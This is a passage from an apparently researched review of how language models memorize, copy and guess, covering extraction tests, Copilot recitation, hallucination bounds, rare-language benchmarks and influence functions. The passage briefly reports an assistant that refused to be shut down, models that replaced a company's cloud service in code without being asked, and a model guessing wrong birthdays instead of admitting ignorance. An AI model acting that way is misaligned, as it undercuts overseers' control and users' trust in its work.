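| Greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

On articles that appeared after training, the rates stayed near zero, so the extra matches are not just the model guessing ordinary phrases.

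For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, the method found 4,324 extractable passages, of which 1,606 had failed the exact test. Of those 1,606, 80% had an exact probability of zero. The differences were typically small changes in spelling, punctuation and syntax. In one case, the model almost never produced the exact text but produced it with different spacing around a dash 78% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions. The exact test's undercount also grows with model size. In Llama 2 7B, only 76 passages failed the exact test but passed the looser one.

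Exact-match tests probably understate how often a model copies near-verbatim, perhaps by a factor of about two. These results give little support to the claim that niche prompts lead to near-verbatim copies. Even with five edits allowed, more than 97% of the Wikipedia passages could not be extracted with a 50-token prompt. Wikipedia and *The Great Gatsby* are also widely copied, so the results are not direct evidence about text that occurs only once.

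### Famous and obscure books

The easiest books to extract are well known, whereas obscure books should be among the easiest if models tended to copy when they had little else to go on. The 15 books with more than 50% coverage in Llama 3.1 70B include four Harry Potter novels, *The Hobbit*, *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Frankenstein*, *Ulysses* and *Waiting for Godot*, and the other five are just as well known. Ma, Domingo and colleagues also found, in *Memorization*, that how much of a book they could extract from Llama 3 70B correlates with its popularity. They conclude that duplication is the likely reason, but they infer this from popularity, and neither they nor Cooper and colleagues count the copies of each book in the training data.

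Some indirect evidence suggests that the number of copies of a book in the training data affects memorization more than the book's fame does. When Wei and colleagues planted popular and unpopular books the same number of times, they found little difference in how much their models memorized. In the 200-book study, several bestsellers have low coverage in Llama 3.1 70B, including *Gone Girl* (2.1%), *Fifty Shades of Grey* (2.7%) and *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* (1.2%). Millions of people bought these books, but probably few websites carry the full text. But anyone may legally post *Pride and Prejudice* or *Frankenstein*, and many sites do.

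Duplication also seems to explain which parts of a book the models memorize. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the seven largest models all memorized the same two regions. Both contain famous quotations, which Cooper and colleagues confirmed appear widely online. Phi 4 reproduced a few parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, although the book should not have been in its training data. These parts were quotations from other sources, including the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A model can therefore reproduce part of an obscure book when that part quotes a common text.

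Coverage is close to zero for books that probably occur once or a few times in the training data. In Llama 3.1 70B, it is 0% for *The Art of Bonsai*, 0.14% for *Building and Operating a Realistic Model Railway*, and 0.2% for a history of Portugal's wars in Africa. Much of what the models reproduce from such books seems to be boilerplate. For example, coverage of David Crabb's *Bad Kid* is between 0.77% and 0.94% in all 14 models, including Phi 4. Models with very different training data get nearly the same score, so they are probably reproducing standard publisher's text. Llama 3.1 70B can often produce some substantive passages from less famous books too, but these are a small part of each book.

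The model-railway manual is probably the closest thing in the sample to the weather-station page. The test was also more favorable to copying than the station owner's request would be, since the prompts were 50 exact tokens from the manual and the model needed only a one-in-a-thousand chance of continuing correctly. It still failed almost everywhere. (The manual is mostly prose, however, so this is weak evidence about code.)

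Longer prompts can extract more of a book. Coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the context increased from 50 tokens to 800. The same change made much less difference for Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her*, which began at about 1%. Because this test needs more compute, Cooper and colleagues ran it on only four Books3 titles, none as obscure as the railway manual. A long enough prompt might therefore recover more from obscure books than the 50-token results suggest.

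Cooper and colleagues point out that extraction tests undercount what a model has memorized, so low coverage is also weaker evidence about what the model has stored than about what it will output. Llama 3.1 70B could have stored parts of the railway manual that it would almost never write out.

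## Code assistants, rare tasks and rare facts

When someone describes a rare task in their own words, a model might copy a source that fits the request, guess the details it hasn't learned, or give the answer to a more common request. Most evidence on these outcomes comes from programming, where researchers can check an answer by running it or comparing it with the documentation.

### What Copilot recited

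GitHub Copilot suggests code as a developer types. During an early trial by nearly 300 employees, an engineer at GitHub (2021) checked how often its suggestions repeated code from its training data. The sample was 453,780 Python suggestions over 396 "user weeks", each a calendar week in which one person used Copilot for Python. A program searched for runs of at least 60 "words" that also appeared in the training data. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, so 60 words is about six lines of code. Code the developer had already typed also counted toward the 60.

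The search found 473 suggestions. Removing near-duplicates left 185. The engineer then set aside 144 that were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or the obvious way to do something with a popular package. The other 41 were recitations, which works out to one in 11,000 suggestions, or one every ten user weeks.

All 41 recitations matched code in at least 10 different training files, and 35 of them matched code in more than 100. In the most extreme case, Copilot filled an empty file with a standard software license that had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. Recitations typically came at the start of a file, when Copilot had little context. Further into a file, the surrounding code was specific to the project, and so were the suggestions. In this sample, copying was associated with generic prompts and widely repeated code. One suggestion for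 a small standalone script came almost directly from robotics coursework, but people had uploaded that coursework in several variations.

This was an early version of Copilot, and GitHub studied its own product. The users were professional developers, and the study doesn't show how many worked with obscure libraries. A search for exact matches of 60 words can also miss a copied script if Copilot renamed a few variables. Still, if Copilot had often copied from rare files, some of the 41 recitations should have matched fewer than 10 files.

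Studies of newer code models have relied on more indirect signs of memorization. *Learned or Memorized?* tested eight open code models on 19 sets of programming problems. It made small changes to each prompt that a person would ignore, then increased the changes step by step. The score for a problem was the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. This assumes that a model that has memorized a problem will fail abruptly when the wording changes, while a model that has learned the method will get worse gradually.

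StarCoder reached 0.8 on APPS, a set of coding challenges, while QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most sets. Scores were below 0.3 for summarizing code and 0.4 to 0.7 for writing tests. Defects4J, a set of real bugs that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data, scored only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other bug-fixing sets. The researchers note that a high score can also mean that the model never learned enough to handle a reworded version of the problem. That is likely for a rare task, so a high score there would be hard to interpret. The scores also don't measure how much code a model copied.

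Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, tried to separate copying from ordinary prediction by comparing a passage's probability after its real opening with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. A passage that is probable after many unrelated openings is just common text. In the largest Llama and OPT models, this explained 55% to 90% of the sequences that a standard extraction test would count as memorized. It also explained about 40% of the sequences in a test set in which each text occurs only once in the training data. The other 60% may be real memorization of texts that occur once, although counts of occurrences can miss near copies, as Huang and colleagues found with Pythia.

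### Copying an idea without its wording

A search for matching text can't detect copying when a model rewrites the source in different words. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for this kind of copying in 50 research proposals and papers written by AI. When an expert found a strong resemblance to earlier work, the researchers emailed its authors to confirm it. Seven of the documents (14%) had a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and five more (10%) took a large part of their method from two or three papers. The total rises from 24% to 36% if we include cases where the researchers could not reach the earlier authors. The documents did not credit these sources.

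This is good evidence that a model can closely follow a single source without copying its words, but weaker evidence about memory. For most of the documents, the software first searched a database of papers and gave the results to the model, so the copied methods may have come from the prompt. The software's plagiarism check discarded only about 1% of proposals. The experts knew they were looking for plagiarism, and they did not judge any human-written proposals, so there is no human rate to compare with the 24%.

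Some requests in mathematics have at most one or two obscure sources. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and an online list tracks which are still open. Some problems listed as open turn out to have solutions in places where few people looked. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems in January 2026, and one of them, number 397, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

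A volunteer-run wiki records such cases. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives its count as 57 problems that AI worked on without significant human help and for which nobody has identified comparable earlier work, and 24 for which earlier work came to light afterwards. In those 24 cases, the model may have trained on the earlier solution and followed it, or it may have found its own proof of something that was not very hard. To tell which, someone would have to compare the two arguments step by step and find out whether the earlier solution was in the training data. Models can also find an obscure source and cite it. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems that the list had not marked as solved.

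### Guessing the name of a rare function

The published test closest to the weather-station request varies how obscure the function is. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces 622 short tasks that use Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. Each task is an unfinished Python program with a comment describing the next step, and the model has to call the right function with valid arguments. Jain and colleagues counted how often each function occurs in The Stack v2, a large collection of public code used to train the StarCoder2 models. The table shows how often three models made a valid call.

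| Occurrences in The Stack v2 | StarCoder2-15B | DeepSeekCoder-33B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 88.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| 11 to 100 | 57.3% | 70.0% | 78.7% |
| 0 to 10 | 24.7% | 34.8% | 38.6% |

GPT-4o failed on 61% of the tasks with rare functions. It called a function that doesn't exist on 33% of these tasks, the right function with the wrong arguments on 21%, and some other real function on 8%.

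The invented names are often sensible. In one task, the comment described getting the latest upgrade details for a "compose deployment", and CodeGemma-7B called `get_latest_upgrade_details`. The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. Guessing a name from the comment would have worked in another task, where the comment described sending DTMF tones and the function is `send_dtmf_tones`. This fits Feldman's point that a learner needs to memorize only the labels it can't work out from other data. Some of the successes with rare functions may therefore also come from guessing.

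These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. The rarest group also includes functions that never occur in the collection, so the test does not measure functions with exactly one source separately. But it shows that the models often failed to learn even the short strings that a rare task requires, which are much easier to store than a page.

### Facts that appear once

Researchers call plausible falsehoods such as the invented function names "hallucinations". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that base models should produce some hallucinations even if their training data contains no errors. (A base model has finished next-token training but not the further training that makes it a chatbot.) Their proof extends an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

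The proof deals with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The singleton rate, $s$, is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of birthday statements, N. The theorem sets a floor on the share of the model's answers that are wrong:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is by comparing the probability it gives to the answers it rates as likely with how often those answers occur in the training data.

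Suppose the training data contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them concern people who appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. The second term of the lower bound subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated learner does nearly this well, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in this example.

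Singletons matter here because they indicate how much the model has not seen, not because models get facts they have seen once wrong. If many people appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all, and the share of singletons is a good estimate of how often the next question will be about someone missing from the data. In Feldman's example, 684 of 1,000 bird photographs were singletons, and the next bird would belong to a species missing from the training data about 68% of the time.

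The best learner therefore memorizes every birthday it has seen once and gets those right, and its errors come from questions about people it has never seen. Real models also get many facts wrong after seeing them once, because a single exposure seldom teaches them enough, so their error rates can be well above the floor. (Training methods that limit what a model can learn from single records, such as differential privacy, would be expected to add to these errors.)

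The theorem has several conditions:

- The facts must be arbitrary. Function names only partly meet this condition, because programmers follow conventions.
- There must be only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when there are several.
- The model must be calibrated. They argue that next-token training tends to produce this, because a badly calibrated model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

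*Innovation* (2026) adds that the original version of the bound gives no information once the training set is large enough compared with the number of possible statements, unless we also assume something about how probabilities are spread.

The theorem's lower bound on errors does not apply to every model. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only outputs random texts from an error-free training set. The second model only copies, and it is a poor model of language because it gives no probability to the many correct texts it has never seen. The theorem is not evidence that good models copy, because it applies to models that spread their probability over new texts, and these models will sometimes be wrong.

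Chatbots could also avoid these errors by admitting that they don't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They blame this partly on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on these tests guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

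### Falling back on the common version of a task

Models can also do badly on a rare task even when the prompt contains everything they need. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on common and rare versions of simple tasks. One task was to decode a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The prompt included the size of the shift and a worked example. A simple program handles every shift equally well, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are by far the most common on the web. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

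Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 could form a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3%. It also did better when the correct answer was ordinary text. Its accuracy on ciphers was 51% when the hidden message was a natural sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

The wrong answers were often fluent. When the hidden message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". In a Pig Latin task, GPT-4 slipped into a more common version of the code. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the consonants at the start of a word to its end and adds "ay". Its versions differ in what they add to words that start with a vowel. When told to add "say", which no version on the web seems to do, GPT-4 wrote "inay" for "in" instead of "insay".

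This gap is smaller in models trained to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1. It formed words from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time. The gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1 was worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

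When a request has many valid answers, choosing a common one may not be an error. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks that did not name a library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use it. For new projects that needed high performance, the models chose Python, a slow language, in 58% of cases and never chose Rust, a fast one.

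These were models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the tendency seems to persist. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites later work in which models overlooked less popular libraries that would have worked equally well. It also cites work in which models replaced one company's cloud service with another's in existing code without being asked.

### Rare programming languages in 2026

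Tests with obscure programming languages are among the best evidence on how recent models handle rare tasks. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in languages invented as jokes or puzzles. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and a program in Shakespeare reads like a play. The prompts included full documentation for the language. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python.

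In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then tested coding agents on four of the languages. These agents can edit files and run programs any number of times before submitting an answer. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best performer in both studies.

| Language | GitHub repositories | Best score from prompting | Score as an agent |
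|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Scores from prompting don't closely follow the number of repositories, so rarity is only part of the explanation. These languages are also hard by design. But the type of failure did change with rarity. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that ran but often did the wrong thing. In the three rarest languages by Sharma and Chopra's grouping (Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare), 70% to 100% of its attempts were not valid programs. Some looked more like ordinary text than the language allowed. For instance, it put visible characters in Whitespace programs, and in Shakespeare programs it gave lines to characters who weren't in the scene.

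The agents succeeded largely by turning a rare task into a common one. In Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, the strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. For one program, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, and the generator's 24,500-byte output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

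Unlike GPT-4, which drifted toward the usual Pig Latin by mistake, the agents fell back on a familiar language deliberately, and they succeeded because they could test their code. Describing the method to weaker agents hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems with the description, but it solved 64 with a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions to the problems.

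These studies tested whether programs worked and did not check whether models had copied them. But when an agent writes Python code to generate a long program, then corrects the program after running it, the result is unlikely to be a copy of a rare training example.

### What makes each outcome more likely

In the weather-station request, each function name has one right answer and one source, as in the tests by Jain and colleagues, so the model has to guess any name it hasn't learned. A guess is most likely to be right when the name follows from what the function does. The rest of the script has many valid answers and thousands of sources, so the model will probably use familiar libraries and common ways of organizing a program.

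With so many open choices, the model is very unlikely to reproduce the page word for word when it samples its output, as the earlier calculation for a 50-token script showed. Many copies of the page in the training data would raise the chances, as they did for Copilot. A prompt in the page's own wording would also raise them, because it could act as the kind of unique index that Prashanth and colleagues described. The sensitivity scores for code models suggest that even small differences in wording can matter.

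The owner can also paste in the documentation, so that the model relies less on what it has stored. Jain and colleagues tried this with StarCoder2-3B, a small code model. Without documentation, it made valid calls on 41.8% of all tasks. Adding the right function's name and a list of its arguments, about 53 tokens on average, raised this to 86.8%. The full documentation, about 685 tokens, raised it only slightly further, to 88.8%. Documentation for the wrong function reduced accuracy. When the search for documentation found the right page only half the time, valid calls to common functions fell from 84.4% to 67.3%.

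## Tracing outputs back to training examples

The tests with rare functions and obscure programming languages showed whether a model's answers worked, but not where they came from. If a model gives the owner of the weather station a script that calls the right functions, it may have relied on the one page that documents the library, on forum posts that quote the page, or on naming conventions that many libraries share.

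Researchers can trace an output back to training examples in three ways. They can search the training data for text that matches the output, which shows what the model could have copied. They can train the model again without a suspected source and check whether the output changes, which shows whether the output depended on that source. Or they can use an influence function to estimate the result of retraining, which takes much less computation but may be wrong. None of these methods measures how much of a document the model has stored.

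### Searching for matching text

The results of a search depend on how much text has to match. OpenAI checked whether test questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data by looking for shared strings of 50 characters, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Matches that short are often stock phrases. A longer match seems to be much better evidence that the output came from the matching document, but the model might still have produced the same output without that document.

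Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 passages. They deleted every exact copy of the completed passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. These models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

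A search of the original data would have found an exact match for all of these passages, but up to 40% of the completions did not depend on an exact match. (Some of the completions that disappeared may also have done so by chance, since two training runs never produce exactly the same model.) The researchers searched for text similar to a random selection of the surviving passages. In every case they found near-duplicates that differed from the passage by fewer than 20 edits and had not been deleted.

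When they also deleted any text that shared a run of five tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. Most of those followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no passage that a model had produced by anything more inventive than piecing together similar text or continuing a pattern. These two processes also explain how a model in *Train Once, Answer All* could reproduce some of the 1,000 sequences removed from its training data.

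A search for long matches can also miss a source. Liu and colleagues took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each by replacing tokens at random. After fine-tuning on copies with about half of their tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce the original. No copy contained a long stretch of it, so the search would have found nothing. These copies were artificial, but people also quote web pages in part, retype them with errors and reformat them.

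### Retraining without a document

Retraining models with and without an example directly tests how much their outputs depend on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman's label memorization score to text by replacing label accuracy with the share of a document's tokens that a model ranks first when given the real text before them. A document's counterfactual memorization score is the average share for models trained on it minus the average share for models that were not.

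They used three collections: news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. They took about 2.1 million documents from each and used them to train 400 models with about 112 million parameters each. Each model trained on a random quarter of the documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300.

Unusual text scored highest. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that weren't. A recipe laid out as a list and a page that mixed English with Arabic both scored about 0.58. A news story about a student's suspension scored 0.28, while automatically generated articles about stock options, which differ mainly in the company and the numbers, scored about 0.04. Some of the hardest texts, such as badly formatted pages, also scored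 low because even models trained on them could not learn them.

News articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorization scores. The correlation was −0.39 among the roughly 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate. As with near-duplicate photographs, a model that didn't train on one copy can learn the same content from another. If a document has ten near-duplicates and each model trains on a random quarter of the data, only about 6% of the models trained without the document also trained without any of its near-duplicates (0.75 to the power 10).

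The models trained for 60 epochs, or passes over their data, although they began to overfit at around epoch 5. Zhang and colleagues explain that the models needed the extra epochs to fit a small dataset well enough to study memorization. Scores rose throughout training, and about 59% of the news articles had increases at every stage the researchers checked. Developers of large models make far fewer passes over far more data, so the scores overstate how much such a model would depend on a page it had seen once. The ranking of examples is more likely to carry over, since repeated text scores low for reasons unrelated to the number of epochs. But larger models memorize more from each exposure, so the scores can't simply be scaled down.

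Even after 60 epochs, these models were far from reciting typical documents. On news articles, they predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in training documents and 31.1% in new ones. Training on particular documents therefore had a substantial effect, about 16 points, but a model that predicts fewer than half the tokens correctly would diverge from the text within a few words under greedy decoding. The score can thus show that a model depends on a document even when the model could not copy that document.

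Zhang and colleagues also measured how much training on one document helped the models predict another. For most new documents, no single training document made a noticeable difference. A few had one or several strong influences, mostly other versions of the same text. The largest influence in their examples, 0.38, was between two copies of one article at slightly different web addresses. Two websites' versions of an agency story about Pope Benedict scored 0.12. Two differently worded reports of a turkey recall scored 0.04, and pairs scoring below 0.02 had no visible connection.

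This gives some support to the idea that a model depends on fewer documents when a text's subject is rare, since a single training document can be the dominant influence on a report that few others resemble. The models were predicting real text one token at a time, with the correct text before each token, so the result is not evidence about copying. Above a memorization score of 0.4, a document's largest influence on any new document fell sharply, perhaps because many such documents were low-quality text that didn't help the models predict anything else.

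The influences were smaller for model-generated text. Zhang and colleagues took 24,576 articles written by Grover, a news-writing model with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how training on each document affected their own small models' predictions of these articles. The largest influences were about half as large as for real new documents. They suggest this is because the sample was fairly small and Grover had trained on more news than the 2.1 million articles in their analysis. They did not retrain Grover, so the test shows whether single documents contain information useful for predicting its articles, not which documents influenced Grover itself.

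### When near-duplicates hide memorization

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, compared the retraining score with what a model would reproduce. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on question-answer pairs. The data included 1,000 questions that appeared once and 100 that appeared five times, once with the original answer and four times with one token of the answer replaced at random. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the 1,500 records, and calculated the influence of every record on every other. They then compared the models' answers to the questions with the originals using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

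| | Questions that appeared once | Questions with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a record on itself (reduction in loss) | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Overlap between the model's answer and the original | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Records that appeared once depended almost entirely on a single training example, and the models reproduced them worst. When a record had near-duplicates, its influence on itself fell to about a third, but the models' answers overlapped five times as much with the original. Even a model that had not trained on the original answer had trained on an average of two of its four variants.

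This is probably the clearest evidence that a model's reliance on one example is not a sign that it will copy that example. The experiment was small, and its results are weak evidence of how often a large model copies in ordinary use. But they are consistent with the experiments with planted texts, in which copying required many repetitions.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Training hundreds of large models to trace one answer would cost too much. An influence function instead starts from one finished model and calculates how it would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Suppose that training finds the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $N$ examples, and add an extra weight $\epsilon$ to example $z$:

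$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

At the minimum, the examples pull the parameters in different directions and these pulls cancel out. Extra weight on $z$ upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until the pulls cancel again. For a small $\epsilon$, we can calculate the shift and then its effect on any quantity $f$ that depends on the parameters:

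$$I_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

- $f$ is usually the log-probability of a particular output, such as the script in the answer to the station's owner. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta f$, lists how much $f$ would change with a small increase in each parameter.
- $L(z,\theta^*)$ is the finished model's loss on the training example. The negative of its gradient is the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the parameters.
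- $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from the minimum.
- Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts the push into a movement. If the rest of the data holds a parameter firmly in place, the same push moves it less.

With one parameter, this calculation is a division. If a training example pushes with a force of 2 and the curvature of the loss is 4, the parameter moves by 0.5 for each unit of extra weight on the example. If the curvature is 400, it moves by 0.005. The result is positive when the movement makes the output more likely. Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/N$ estimates the effect of adding another copy of the example, and setting it to $-1/N$ estimates the effect of removing the example.

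For large models, the Hessian is too big to store. It has one row and one column for each parameter, so a model with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10^21 entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers and describes the curvature within each layer with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 256 trillion entries. The two tables have about 16 million each.

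The formula also assumes that training reached a single lowest point, but developers usually stop training large models well before that. Grosse and colleagues therefore instead estimate how the finished model would change if the example had more weight and the model had to stay close to its current parameters and outputs. Their approximation matched direct solutions to this problem about as well as a much slower standard method did, but they did not compare it with full retraining. They also left out the layers that combine information from different positions in the text, and they examined models before fine-tuning.

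Limited compute also restricted how much training data Grosse and colleagues could search, because a full search would require a gradient for every passage. For most of their work they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, only a fraction of the data. This is a serious problem for rare requests, because a page that is the only source for an answer will usually be missing from the results. If a model trained on a trillion tokens and the researchers scan 2.5 billion, the chance that the scan includes any particular page is 1 in 400.

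### Whether a few documents dominate

Grosse and colleagues applied their method to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, using prompts that ranged from simple facts to arithmetic and conversations with an AI assistant. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of scanned passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence on an output, but no single passage dominated.

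A score of 1 on their scale means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare. For the eight prompts whose scores they plotted, no passage scored above 1, and a score of 1 is far too low to account for a long output. They conclude that the model learned to produce these outputs from many passages together.

They also looked for copying by selecting training passages that shared many words with an output, then ranking them by influence. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case in which the assistant had copied a sentence or followed the ideas of a whole paragraph. To check that the method could detect copying, they used six prompts that led the model to complete famous passages. The highest-ranked training passages all contained the exact text.

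The scores in this check were sometimes tiny. When the 52-billion-parameter model completed the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* word for word, the most influential passage was a book review that quoted the sentence, and it scored only 0.009. By this estimate, adding another copy of the review to the training data would make the sentence less than 1% more probable. The output hardly depended on any one document, presumably because the sentence already appears so often in the training data.

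A training passage can also have a very high influence score for an output that copies none of its sentences. In one conversation, the user asked for false answers, and the assistant replied that the prime minister of Canada was Justin Bieber, who had made Nickelback the official government band. For the smallest model, the most influential passage was a blog post about remixing a Nickelback song. Its score of 2.57 implies that another copy in the training data would make the whole joke about 13 times more probable. The post had nothing to do with Canadian politics, and its influence came almost entirely from a few shared words.

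In the larger models, influential passages more often shared a theme with the output and less often shared its wording. When the assistant refused to be shut down, the most influential passages for the smallest model shared only phrases such as "continue existing" with its response. For the largest model, one was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks why its crew has to leave. This makes it harder to find a large model's sources by searching for matching text.

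Passages had a noticeable influence only when words related to the prompt came before words related to the output. A sentence that mentioned the first president of the United States and then George Washington helped the model complete "The first President of the United States was", but a sentence with the two in the opposite order had almost no effect. This could affect requests like the station owner's. Documentation often gives a function's name before its purpose, but someone who describes the purpose and asks for the name needs the reverse order. Sample scripts with a comment above each function call have that order.

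None of these prompts was chosen for being rare. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) came closer by comparing factual questions with mathematical ones. The study used two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

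Much the same documents influenced the model's answers to math questions of the same type, even though the numbers differed. Many of these documents explained the method or carried it out in code, and the 500 most influential documents for a question almost never contained its answer. Each factual question depended on a mostly separate set of documents. The top 500 included a document with the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Some of these documents were in Spanish or Portuguese, so the model could not have copied its English answer from them word for word.

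Individual documents influenced factual answers more than mathematical ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. The influence of the top documents also varied more across factual questions. Ruis and colleagues attribute this variation to the model's reliance on specific, infrequent documents that the sample might or might not include. This supports the idea that rare answers depend on fewer sources. The lower rate for the larger model also fits this idea, since the researchers asked it more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

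But they also found that, for the larger model, the top documents accounted for a smaller share of the total influence on factual answers than on mathematical answers. They suggest that a model has to see a fact several times to memorize it, although they say the difference could be noise. Because they had only a sample of the training data, they could not tell whether a model had learned an obscure fact from one document or from ten.

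A simpler calculation uses a small model and all of its training data, so it needs no sampling. *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that, at the end of training, the final-layer parameters for each token are a weighted sum of training examples. For 58% of the tokens in a model with 117 million parameters, fewer than ten examples had large weights. This is partly because rare tokens have few examples to begin with. By definition, an example's weight also shrinks as the model learns to predict it, so this measure of importance can leave out the text that the model predicts best.

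### How reliable the scores are

Influence functions on language models have the same problem, according to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. Training normally minimizes the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. They compare this with a loss based on the odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, and the gradients are related by

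$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{ordinary}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{odds}}$$

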